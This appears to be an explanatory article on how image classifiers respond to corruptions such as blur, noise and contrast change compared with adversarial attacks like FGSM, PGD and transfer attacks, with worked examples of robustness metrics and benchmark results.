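# How image classifiers respond to blur, contrast change, noise and masking, and how this compares with adversarial attacks

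## Image classifiers, corruptions and attacks

An image classifier is a computer model that gives an image a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "panda" or "gibbon", and outputs the class with the highest score. The best classifiers are right about most of the clean photographs in the standard test collections, but altering a photograph can make them misclassify one they had classified correctly, sometimes even when a person wouldn't notice the change.

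A classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a panda may mislabel a copy that has been blurred, as if the camera had moved, or partly covered by a grey square. It may also mislabel a copy that looks untouched but in which each pixel value has been raised or lowered by a tiny amount, calculated to push the classifier towards an error. In a well-known example of this calculated change, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered an image for GoogLeNet, a classifier of the time, by no more than the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints the picture and shows that the classifier's label changed from panda to gibbon.

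A corruption is a change to an image, such as blur, noise or lower contrast, that is applied without looking at how the classifier responds. A mask is a plain cover over part of the image, such as a grey square, and it also doesn't depend on the classifier. An adversarial attack is a change found by searching for one that makes the classifier err. Corruptions are easy to test and attacks take a lot of work, so it is important to know how well a classifier's score on one predicts its score on the other.

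### From pixels to an answer

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. In an 8-bit image, these are whole numbers from 0 to 255. An image 32 pixels square is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Research code usually divides them by 255 to scale them to between 0 and 1, so papers give the size of a change as a fraction such as 8/255, meaning eight steps on the original scale. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that attack programs clip any value outside the allowed range to keep the altered image valid.

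The classifier passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple non-linear function to them, and the last layer produces one score per class. During training, a program runs labelled images through the model, calculates a loss that measures how badly the scores fit the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images on which the highest-scoring class is the true one. It doesn't measure confidence, so a panda image classified correctly with a score of 0.4 counts as much as one with a score of 0.99.

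Most of the published figures come from two image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. ImageNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, some as specific as dog breeds. CIFAR-10 has images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane and truck, and reserves 10,000 of them for testing. The best ordinary models reach 99.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, according to figures collected in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

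### Average case and worst case

Both kinds of robustness can start from one object, the error set E: all the possible images on which the classifier gives a wrong answer. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define them this way. Let q be the distribution of corrupted images, which a tester samples by drawing a photograph and applying a random corruption to it. Then

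corruption robustness = P[x ∉ E], with x drawn from q.

In words, it is the probability that a randomly corrupted image is not an error. For the adversarial kind, let p be the distribution of clean images, d(x, E) the distance from an image x to the nearest member of the error set, and ε the perturbation budget, the largest change an attack may make. Then

adversarial robustness = P[d(x, E) > ε], with x drawn from p.

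This is the share of clean images that have no error within distance ε. An image the classifier already gets wrong is in E, at distance zero, so it counts as a failure for every ε.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced the corruption benchmark ImageNet-C, describes the same contrast as average-case versus worst-case performance. Its formula for the adversarial case is slightly wrong. Read literally, the formula uses the single change that does the most harm when added to every image, whereas the usual test searches for a separate change for each image.

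The two measures can disagree about a single photograph. Ford and colleagues added random noise to a panda picture from ImageNet, and the classifier labelled about one noisy copy in a thousand "miniature poodle". Errors that rare barely change the average accuracy under noise. Yet an attack on the same picture found an error ("indri", a kind of lemur) at a distance of 0.024 from the original, while a typical noisy copy was 31.4 away. The photograph therefore counts as an error under any attack budget above 0.024.

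Average-case and worst-case robustness also differ in how well they can be measured. A few thousand random draws give a good estimate of an average, but no amount of random sampling can establish a worst case. Computing the worst case exactly is intractable in general, and *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that for the usual perturbation budgets it is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Testers therefore attack the model and count the images it still classifies correctly. *RobustBench* (2020), which ranks defended models on a public leaderboard, points out that this count gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since a better attack might cause more errors. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives some reasons why an attack may fail on a fragile model, including that the attack is weak or that the model obscures the gradient the attack needs. Mathematical certificates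 give a lower bound, which is often far below the true figure.

### How large a change is

Two definitions of the distance between images are in common use. If a grey image of three pixels with values 100, 150 and 200 is altered to 103, 146 and 200, the changes are +3, −4 and 0. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change, ignoring sign, which here is 4. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which here is √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5.

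Adding 4 to every pixel instead leaves the ℓ∞ norm at 4 but raises the ℓ2 norm to √48, or about 6.9. Adding 5 to only one pixel makes both norms 5. So an ℓ∞ budget of 4 allows the smaller change to every pixel but not the larger change to one, while an ℓ2 budget of 5 does the opposite.

The standard budgets in Bunzel's survey of defended models are ℓ∞ 8/255 or ℓ2 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and ℓ∞ 4/255 for ImageNet. The two CIFAR-10 budgets are not interchangeable. Changing all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 change of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, yet the ℓ2 budget allows a single value to change by 127/255. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, ran 15 attacks on 16 models and found that the order of two defences could change with the budget, so results at a single budget can mislead. They recommend plotting accuracy against the budget,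 ε, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still treats that curve as the main tool of evaluation.

### What the attacker can see

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model, as well as in the budget for changing the image. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and weights. Testers make this strong assumption because they want the worst case. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. In a score-based attack, such as the random-search method Square Attack, the output includes the class scores, so the attacker can tell whether a small change helped. In a decision-based attack, the model returns only its final answer, so the attacker can't tell a change that almost worked from one that did nothing. Dong and colleagues also describe an attack that needs no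 queries, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it, and hopes the result also works on the target model.

Most white-box attacks use the slope, or gradient, of the loss. The slope gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose a little. Suppose the slopes at the three grey pixels are +0.02, −0.05 and +0.01 per step, and the ℓ∞ budget is 4. The most harmful move, if the slopes hold steady, is to raise the outer pixels by 4 and lower the middle one by 4, which lifts the loss by about 4 × (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.01) = 0.32. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

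x′ = x + ε · sign(slope of the loss at x).

FGSM uses only the sign of each pixel's slope, so it changes every pixel by the full budget. These changes all push the model's output in the same direction, so their combined effect is slight with three pixels but large with thousands. This is how Goodfellow and colleagues explain why changes too small to see can fool a classifier. They trained a simple linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images after FGSM with ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale.

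FGSM takes one step, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that it was designed for speed rather than to find the smallest possible change. In a deep network the slope shifts as the image changes, so a single long step can miss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard test. PGD takes many short steps, recomputing the slope after each one and pulling the image back to the edge of the budget if a step exceeds it. It starts from a random point within the budget, and careful testers run it from several. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 starting points on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They concluded that other slope-following attacks would probably not do much better, but granted that isolated points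 with higher loss might exist.

People who want to fool a classifier often make simple changes to an image instead of searching for a change fitted to that classifier. NIST's examples of real-world evasion attacks include a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers picked out 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had mostly used simple techniques such as cropping, masking or blurring. Some authors therefore call any such change an "attack". Here the word refers only to changes that a search has fitted to the classifier, so a fixed blur is still called a corruption and a fixed cover a mask, even when they are meant to fool it.

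### When the true label does not survive

All of these tests score the classifier's answer on the altered image against the original image's label. This is fair only if the label still applies, which Ford and colleagues explicitly assume. The budget, which limits how much an attack can change the image, exists largely to keep that assumption true. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that without a budget, an attack should always succeed eventually, if only by turning the image into a real picture of something else.

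Limiting the size of a perturbation does not always keep an image's correct label from changing. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a handwritten "3" into a "5" by changing 20 pixels. They then altered digits by hand within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, and people gave 88% of them a new label. One defended model had been proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change within that budget. It agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-altered digits, because it kept its original answers when the correct labels had changed.

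The problem also occurs at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, which is far smaller than the 0.4 used on the mostly black-and-white digits. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people the images that had fooled their best model under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. They estimate that 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label. For example, one image labelled "horse" no longer looked like a horse. The 10% is a rough figure because their human study was small. If it is about right, a model could get a perfect score on this test only by giving some images labels that people reject.

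Corruptions can also invalidate an image's label, usually by obscuring the object rather than by turning it into another one. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest of ImageNet-C's five severity levels because the object is often no longer visible at that level.

### Success rate and robust accuracy

Two easily confused scores describe the outcome of an attack. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 test images right before the attack. Afterward, it still gets 60 of those 80 right, and the 20 it originally got wrong remain wrong.

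Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 test images correctly, and still labels 60 of those 80 correctly after an attack. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images classified correctly under attack, here 60%. For attacks that aim for any wrong answer, Dong and colleagues define attack success rate as the share of initially correct images that the classifier gets wrong after the attack, here 20 of 80, or 25%. The two figures need not add up to 100%, because the success rate leaves out images the classifier got wrong before the attack. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate, here 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60.

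The choice of score can reverse a ranking. A second classifier that falls from 95 correct images to 66 has better robust accuracy than the first, at 66%, but the attack succeeded on 29 of those 95 images, or 31%, compared with 25% for the first. Success rate measures only the damage done by the attack, while robust accuracy measures how often the classifier is still correct under attack. Papers also calculate success rate with different denominators. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides by all samples, which would lower the first classifier's 25% to 20%.

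A fixed corruption such as blur can, by chance, turn a wrong answer into a right one. If 5 of the 60 correct answers after blurring came from images that the classifier first got wrong, then the blur broke 25 of the original 80 correct answers, not 20. The accuracy is still 60%, but the classifier lost 31% of its original correct answers, a figure that can't be calculated from the two accuracies alone.

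Such reversals hardly matter for attacks, so the conversion is safe enough to use on published results. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's ℓ∞ list scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255, so the attack makes the model misclassify about one in five of the images it had classified correctly.

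## Deciding which failures to test for

A tester can't run every corruption and every attack, so the choice has to start from the conditions in which the classifier will work. Some changes to an image aren't meant to fool the classifier, such as when the camera shakes, rain falls on the lens, or a phone compresses the picture before sending it. Others come from a person who wants a wrong answer. Security engineers describe that person's aims, knowledge and capabilities in a threat model.

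### Describing the attacker

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that a threat model should specify whether the attacker needs one particular wrong answer or would accept any, what they know about the model, and how many images they can submit to it. It should also specify whether the attacker or the defender moves first. A defender who can watch an attack and then retrain has a large advantage over one whose model must withstand attacks invented later.

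The last item is what the attacker may do to the image, which varies widely. In the strictest case, the attacker receives an image and must return a copy that nobody can tell from the original. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has more freedom, because viewers will put up with obvious cropping as long as they can follow the fight. A banned visitor trying to get past a face-recognition camera can wear any disguise that the guards won't find suspicious. A spammer can create an image from scratch as long as it carries the advertisement, and a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show it anything.

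A small perturbation budget makes most sense at the strict end of this range. If the attacker doesn't need to hide the change, a limit of 8/255 per pixel value excludes the easy methods they would probably try first.

An attacker's access to the model matters as much as their freedom to act. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), judge white-box attacks impractical against most companies because someone with that much access usually has easier ways to do harm. They make an exception for models that a company ships to its users, who can take the software apart. In their example, people extracted a list of trusted text strings from an antivirus product and inserted them into malicious files to make the files look harmless.

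The table applies these considerations to four deployments.

| Deployment | What alters the image | Attacker's knowledge and queries | Must the change go unnoticed? | Tests to run first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera sorting parts in a factory | Blur, poor light, dirt on the lens | No likely attacker | Not applicable | Noise, blur and contrast changes at the strengths the camera produces; masks |
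| Road-sign reader in a car | Weather, motion blur, stickers, fallen or covered signs | Passer-by, usually without access to the model | Usually not | Corruptions, masks and rotations, then printed patches |
| Filter for banned images on a social network | Compression by the site; cropping, noise or covers added by users | Sees only "accepted" or "refused"; few tries per account | No, but the content must stay recognisable | Simple changes at many strengths; attacks built on several substitute models |
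| Image filter inside a phone app | The phone's camera; any edit by its owner | Can extract the model and query it without limit | Depends on who else sees the image | White-box attacks at several budgets, Square Attack as a check, and corruptions |

### Tests of commercial services

In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, an early test of a deployed system, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) used only random noise to cause errors in a Google service that returns a list of labels for an image. They added impulse noise to photographs and submitted them to the service's demonstration website. At a density of 10%, impulse noise sets about 5% of the colour values to 0 and another 5% to 255. They started at a density of 5% and raised it in steps of five percentage points until the service returned completely different labels. This took an average density of 14.25% across 100 ImageNet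 photographs, and 35% was enough for all of them. Making the service miss a face took more noise, with an average density of 23.8% across 40 portraits.

At most seven noisy copies of each ImageNet photograph were therefore enough to change its label. The experimenters knew nothing about the model and added random noise, but they used the model's output to decide when to stop, so the procedure lies between a corruption test and a very crude attack. They counted changed labels rather than errors, because nobody checked whether the original labels were right.

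Hosseini and colleagues then passed the noisy images through a noise filter before submitting them, and the service returned mostly the same labels as for the clean originals. But they had matched the filter to the type of noise, and they did not test it against an attacker who knows about the filter and works around it.

These results describe the service as it was in April 2017. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (Apte, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2019) reported a similar weakness to rotation, which straightening the image mostly corrected. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) found that simple image changes still alter some decisions by three commercial image services.

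Optimised attacks built on substitute models also work on such services, though not reliably. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tried them on four companies' services. Averaged over many combinations of substitute and attack, Google's service mislabelled 23.2% of the images, Baidu's 19.3%, Amazon's 7.1% and Alibaba's 6.4%.

They then tried a cruder attack, raising or lowering every pixel value at random by 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale. They redrew the noise up to 1,000 times until it fooled the substitute. This noise produced error rates of 39.1% at Google, 36.7% at Baidu, 16.5% at Amazon and 25.4% at Alibaba, all well above the averages for the optimised attacks.

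Size partly explains this result. Noise that moves every value by the full 0.1 has the largest ℓ2 norm possible under that ℓ∞ limit, and Mao and colleagues found that success on the services rose closely with the ℓ2 norm. The result shows that a change fitted precisely to the wrong model may work less well than a larger, rougher one, but not that random noise beats an optimised change of equal ℓ2 size.

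### Attacking through a substitute

When researchers test how well attacks transfer from a substitute model to its target, they often train both models on the same images. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, examined what happens when the attacker guesses wrong about the training data, the architecture or the balance between classes. They used three two-class tasks: bikes and motorbikes, cats and dogs, and men and women. For each task, they collected 10,000 images through Bing and 10,000 through Google. They trained three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11) on each collection at four class balances, from 50:50 to 20:80, for a total of 72 models.

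The experimenters then used each model as a substitute for attacking every model trained on the same task. The attacker's model could match or differ from the victim's in each of data, architecture and balance, which gives eight combinations. They compared seven optimised attacks, including FGSM, PGD and TI-FGSM (a variant of FGSM designed to transfer), with six simple changes: blur, Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper (impulse) noise, greyscale, inverted colours and a black square in a random position. For methods with adjustable strength, they chose the setting that fooled the attacker's own model most often while keeping the average structural similarity to the originals at 0.4 or more, where identical images score 1.

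Comparing each optimised attack with each simple change in all eight combinations gave 7 × 6 × 8 = 336 comparisons per task. The simple change had the higher success rate in 79 of them (24%) for bikes and motorbikes, 81 (24%) for cats and dogs, and 101 (30%) for men and women. This happened mostly when the two architectures differed, which is also when the optimised attacks did badly. TI-FGSM generally had a higher success rate than the simple changes. The black square was the most effective simple change, but it also altered the images most.

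Alecci and colleagues call simple changes "solid offensive black-box techniques", but they also say these changes were generally not effective against their networks. Both can be true, since a weak change can still outperform an attack that barely transfers, and counting how often this happens doesn't show by how much.

The comparison also leaves out an attacker who queries the victim. Square Attack was one of the seven, but it ran against the substitute, so its poor results are weak evidence of how it would perform against the victim. The similarity limit was also loose, since most of the optimised attacks could change a pixel value by up to 0.3 (about 77/255), nearly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. The comparison used two classes and old architectures, so the exact percentages probably won't apply to a modern classifier with 1,000 classes.

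The closest thing to a replication is *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025), by much the same team, which repeated the three tasks with 240 models and about 130,000 tests. TI-FGSM was again the strongest attack, and the black square and blur sometimes beat Square Attack and a repeated form of FGSM. Most of the new models had trained on altered images as a defence. In 20.53% of assessments, this made a model more vulnerable than one without the defence. Nearly three quarters of these failures involved attacks that had done little damage before the defence.

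The paper gives the share of failures in each combination, but some combinations contain far more tests than others. After adjustment for this, the defence backfired in roughly 8% of tests where the attacker's model matched the victim's in all three respects, and in about 26% where the data matched but the architecture and balance did not. A defender who tests only with a perfectly informed attacker would miss most of these failures.

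Other teams have studied parts of this problem. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies the same kinds of mismatch to detectors of faked media, with class balance held equal. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks transfer better from substitute models trained on attacked images than from ordinary ones. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models and found that a more robust substitute did not reliably give better transfer. These last two findings are compatible because the ranking includes only defended models.

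*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that the common practice of testing with a single substitute model can overestimate how well attacks transfer. A tester concerned about black-box attacks should therefore use several substitutes with different architectures, and also test simple changes such as blur or noise.

### Whether small-norm attacks are realistic

Gilmer and colleagues found that more than fifty papers on defences used essentially the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may only make changes with a small norm. They looked for a real product whose attacker would need to make an undetectable change, and found no compelling case. In the usual example, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. A vandal could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no expertise and works on every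 model, and cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

The norm of a change is also a poor measure of whether people will notice it. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images the change is large in any of the usual norms.

An attacker who can use any image can even submit unaltered ones until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and a defence that lowers accuracy on clean images makes it easier. In Bunzel's CIFAR-10 results, the most robust model misclassifies 6.4% of clean images and the best ordinary model 0.5%, so this attacker would find errors about 13 times as often in the robust model.

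They also tried larger changes on the handwritten-digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attacks within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. When they altered only the background, leaving the digit readable, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle fooled it after a median of six queries.

The argument for worst-case testing is that a list of realistic attacks includes only those somebody has thought of. A worst-case search looks for any harmful change within a size limit, whatever method a future attacker might use to find it. Average scores can miss such changes, and *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that good average performance can hide egregious errors.

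Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 critique, disagrees with part of it in the paper itself. He argues that the share of possible images that cause errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them and use them against other models. The images that FGSM produces are a tiny share of all possible images, yet most undefended models fail on them. A footnote in the paper adds that random changes affect a model's output less than optimised ones do, so a good score on random changes is weak evidence that a model can withstand a capable attacker.

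This answers the objection that small-norm tests are pointless, but the protection covers only changes within the budget. The background changes to the digits fell outside it, and so would a bag over a stop sign. To partly address unforeseen changes like these, Gilmer and colleagues suggest keeping some families of transformation out of training and then testing the model on them.

The weight given to a worst-case score should then depend on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do. Raff and colleagues calculate how accurate a robust model must be to break even with an ordinary model that has 95% accuracy when 1% of inputs are attacks. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that the robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on clean ones, and that all errors are equally harmful. The robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is at least 95% − (95%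 × 1%) = 94.05%, before counting the extra cost of training it.

Bunzel's most robust CIFAR-10 model, however, does much worse under attack than on clean images, so it makes fewer errors overall than the best ordinary model only if attackers alter more than about 7.3% of the images. If an error caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold drops to about 0.8%. Few operators know what share of their images attackers alter, but Raff and colleagues recommend carefully relabelling a random sample of inputs, which gives a probable upper limit.

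## Measuring the effect of noise, blur and contrast change

To test a classifier on simple corruptions, the tester measures the classifier's error on clean images, applies each corruption to the same images at each severity, records the error for every combination of corruption and severity, and combines the errors into a summary score. The corruptions don't depend on the model, so the same set of corrupted images can be used to test every classifier.

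The standard test set is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. It has three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital changes (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each of these 15 types has five levels of severity, so there are 75 altered copies of every photograph. CIFAR-10-C contains the same kinds of changes, applied to the small images of CIFAR-10.

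A classifier trained on these 15 corruptions will look more robust than it is. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage such training and expect anyone who does it to say so. They supply four more corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for researchers to tune their methods on.

### What each corruption does to the pixels

The formulas and constants below follow YAMLE, a software library that adapts the original ImageNet-C code. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and "clip" keeps them in that range.

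Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to each colour value:

x′ = clip(x + σz), with z drawn from the standard normal distribution.

At severity 1, σ is 0.08, or about 20 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. This is five times the usual ImageNet attack budget of 4/255 and the same noise Ford and colleagues added to their panda picture. At severity 5, σ is 0.38, or about 97 steps.

For impulse noise, the constant is the density p, the share of colour values that the noise sets to 0 or 1. On average, Hosseini and colleagues needed a density between those of severities 3 and 4 to change the labels from Google's service.

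Shot noise imitates a sensor that counts particles of light. For a pixel of value x, the program draws a random count with an average of c times x, then divides it by c. The standard deviation is √(x/c), so bright areas get more noise than dark ones. A white pixel receives an average of 60 particles at severity 1 and three at severity 5.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The grid of weights is called a kernel, and the operation is a convolution:

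x′(i, j) = Σ k(a, b) · x(i − a, j − b), where the weights k add up to 1.

A row of four grey pixels has the values 0, 0, 200 and 200 on the 8-bit scale, with a sharp edge in the middle. Blurring the row with a kernel of ¼, ½ and ¼ changes the second pixel to ¼ × 0 + ½ × 0 + ¼ × 200 = 50 and the third to 150. The brightness now rises in three steps instead of one.

The types of blur differ mainly in their kernels. Defocus blur uses a disc of nearly equal weights, which covers about 30 pixels at severity 1 and more than 300 at severity 5. Motion blur spreads the weights along a line at a random angle. Zoom blur averages the image with slightly enlarged copies of itself. Frosted-glass blur shuffles neighbouring pixels as well as blurring the image.

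Contrast reduction moves every value towards the mean m of its colour channel in that image:

x′ = m + c(x − m).

Three grey pixels with values 100, 150 and 200 have a mean of 150. With c = 0.4, they become 130, 150 and 170. With c = 0.05, they become 147.5, 150 and 152.5, so their range shrinks from 100 to 5. Stretching the values again would not restore the picture exactly, because an 8-bit file rounds them to whole numbers. At severity 5, a channel that used all 256 levels has only 13 or 14 left.

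| Corruption | Constant | ImageNet-C, severities 1 to 5 | CIFAR-10-C, severities 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation σ | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 | 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 |
| Impulse noise | Share p of values replaced | 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.17, 0.27 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 |
| Defocus blur | Radius of the disc in pixels | 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1, 1.5 |
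| Contrast | Share c of the contrast kept | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.75, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 |

The most severe Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C is weaker than severity 2 in ImageNet-C, so readers can't interpret a severity number without knowing which benchmark it comes from.

### From error rates to a single score

Some corruptions are harder than others. AlexNet, the 2012 network that Hendrycks and Dietterich chose as their reference, misclassified 56.5% of images with altered brightness and 92.3% of those with impulse noise, averaged over the five severities. To put the corruptions on a common scale, they divide a model's errors by AlexNet's. If E(s) is the model's error at severity s of one corruption and A(s) is AlexNet's, the corruption error is

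CE = [E(1) + E(2) + E(3) + E(4) + E(5)] / [A(1) + A(2) + A(3) + A(4) + A(5)].

Suppose a classifier has a clean error of 22%, and errors of 30%, 35%, 45%, 70% and 90% at the five severities of contrast reduction. These five errors add up to 270. AlexNet's actual error on contrast averages 85.3%, so its five errors add up to 426.5. The classifier's corruption error for contrast is therefore 270/426.5, or 63.3%.

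The mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's errors also weights the corruptions unequally. Cutting the average error rate by one percentage point lowers the corruption error by 1.8 points for brightness but only 1.1 for impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich accept any reference model, including an imaginary one that is always wrong, which would make mCE a plain average of the error rates.

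In the 2019 results, AlexNet had a clean error of 43.5%, and ResNet-50, a much deeper network from 2015, had a clean error of 23.9% and an mCE of 76.7. Because mCE is scaled relative to AlexNet's errors, it isn't the percentage of corrupted images that ResNet-50 got wrong. Multiplying each of ResNet-50's corruption errors by AlexNet's average error for that corruption, then averaging the results, gives an ordinary error rate of about 61%.

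AlexNet's average error on the corrupted images was about 79%. Corruption raised AlexNet's error by 35 percentage points and ResNet-50's by 37. ResNet-50, the newer network, made fewer errors on corrupted images because it made fewer errors on clean images to begin with.

Relative mCE measures this loss. It subtracts the clean error from each of the five errors, for both the model and AlexNet, then divides the model's total by AlexNet's. For the imaginary classifier on contrast, the result is (270 − 5 × 22) / (426.5 − 5 × 43.5) = 160/209, or 76.6%. Hendrycks and Dietterich printed the formula without the brackets needed to show that the clean error is subtracted five times, but their published scores fit this version.

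ResNet-50 has a relative mCE of 105.0, and the VGG networks, which came between AlexNet and ResNet, have between 111 and 123. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness to corruption had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that the gains in mCE came mostly from better overall accuracy. DenseNet-121 was an exception, with more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6%) but a lower mCE (73.4) and a lower relative mCE (92.8).

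A poor model can have a low relative mCE. A model that guesses at random among the 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time on both clean and corrupted images, so its relative mCE is 0, although its mCE would be about 129. Relative mCE is useful for comparing models with similar clean errors, while mCE better indicates how often a model will be wrong.

### Stability under very small changes

ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark, tests whether a classifier's output stays the same while an image changes very slightly. It consists of ten kinds of short image sequences, each with more than 30 frames. In one kind, the photograph shifts sideways by one pixel per frame. In others, it tilts, brightens or grows a little.

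The flip probability is the share of steps at which the top class changes. For m sequences of n frames,

FP = (number of frames whose top class differs from that of the frame before) / (m(n − 1)).

The frames in a noise sequence have no natural order, so the classifier's prediction on each frame is compared with its prediction on the clean first frame. The classifier's flip probability divided by AlexNet's is its flip rate, and the average flip rate over the ten kinds of perturbation is the mean flip rate (mFR).

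The flip probability is calculated without the true label. If a classifier labels five frames of a cat "cat, cat, dog, cat, cat", it is right on four of the five frames, but its label changes at two of the four steps between frames, so its flip probability is 50%. A classifier that labels all five frames "dog" is always wrong but has a flip probability of zero.

ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its top class at 15.6% of the steps in sequences that slowly rescale the image, or almost five times over 31 frames that a person would find nearly identical. Models can also rank differently on stability than on accuracy under corruption. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7) but a better mean flip rate (66.9 against 72.8). A tester would want both figures for a camera that watches a moving scene, because a label that keeps changing between frames can cause trouble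 even when it is usually right.

The frames in ImageNet-P differ by small amounts, as attacked images differ from their originals, but the flip rate measures average rather than worst-case behavior.

### How the image files can change the result

The published ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEGs. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and random noise consists largely of fine detail, so saving a noisy image as a JPEG alters the noise.

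Ford and colleagues found that this can make a large difference when they tested an Inception v3 network trained on images with Gaussian noise. They ran the corruption code themselves and passed the noisy images straight to the network, without saving them. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, it classified 57% of them correctly. On the published, compressed files for the same corruption and severity, its accuracy was 10%. In one example, the network labelled the unsaved image "space shuttle" with 99% confidence and the compressed one "submarine" with 52%, although a person can hardly see any difference between the two.

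The file format also changed how much training on noise appeared to help. Averaged over all severities of Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network scored 67.5% against 40.3% for an ordinary Inception v3 when the images stayed in memory. On the published files, its lead shrank to 40.3% against 36.6%.

The benchmark's maintainers nonetheless strongly prefer the published files, according to the instructions reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, because everyone then tests on exactly the same images. That is a good reason to use them when comparing a score with published ones. To measure the effect of noise alone, a tester has to apply it in memory, and should record the software version and random seed. Rewritten code can also change the test. YAMLE, for example, uses its own routine for motion blur. CIFAR-10-C avoids the compression problem because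 its files store the pixel values as plain arrays.

### What a severity number means

The five severity levels rank versions of the same corruption, but they aren't matched in difficulty across corruptions, so fog and blur at severity 3 may not be equally hard to classify. Two recent papers measure how much difficulty can differ between corruptions at the same level.

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, compared clean photographs with corrupted copies at every severity. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

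PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / mean squared change), in decibels (dB).

A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and a drop of 6 dB means the typical change has doubled. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08 should give a PSNR of 21.9 dB. Becker and colleagues measured 22.3 dB, slightly more because clipping removes some of the noise.

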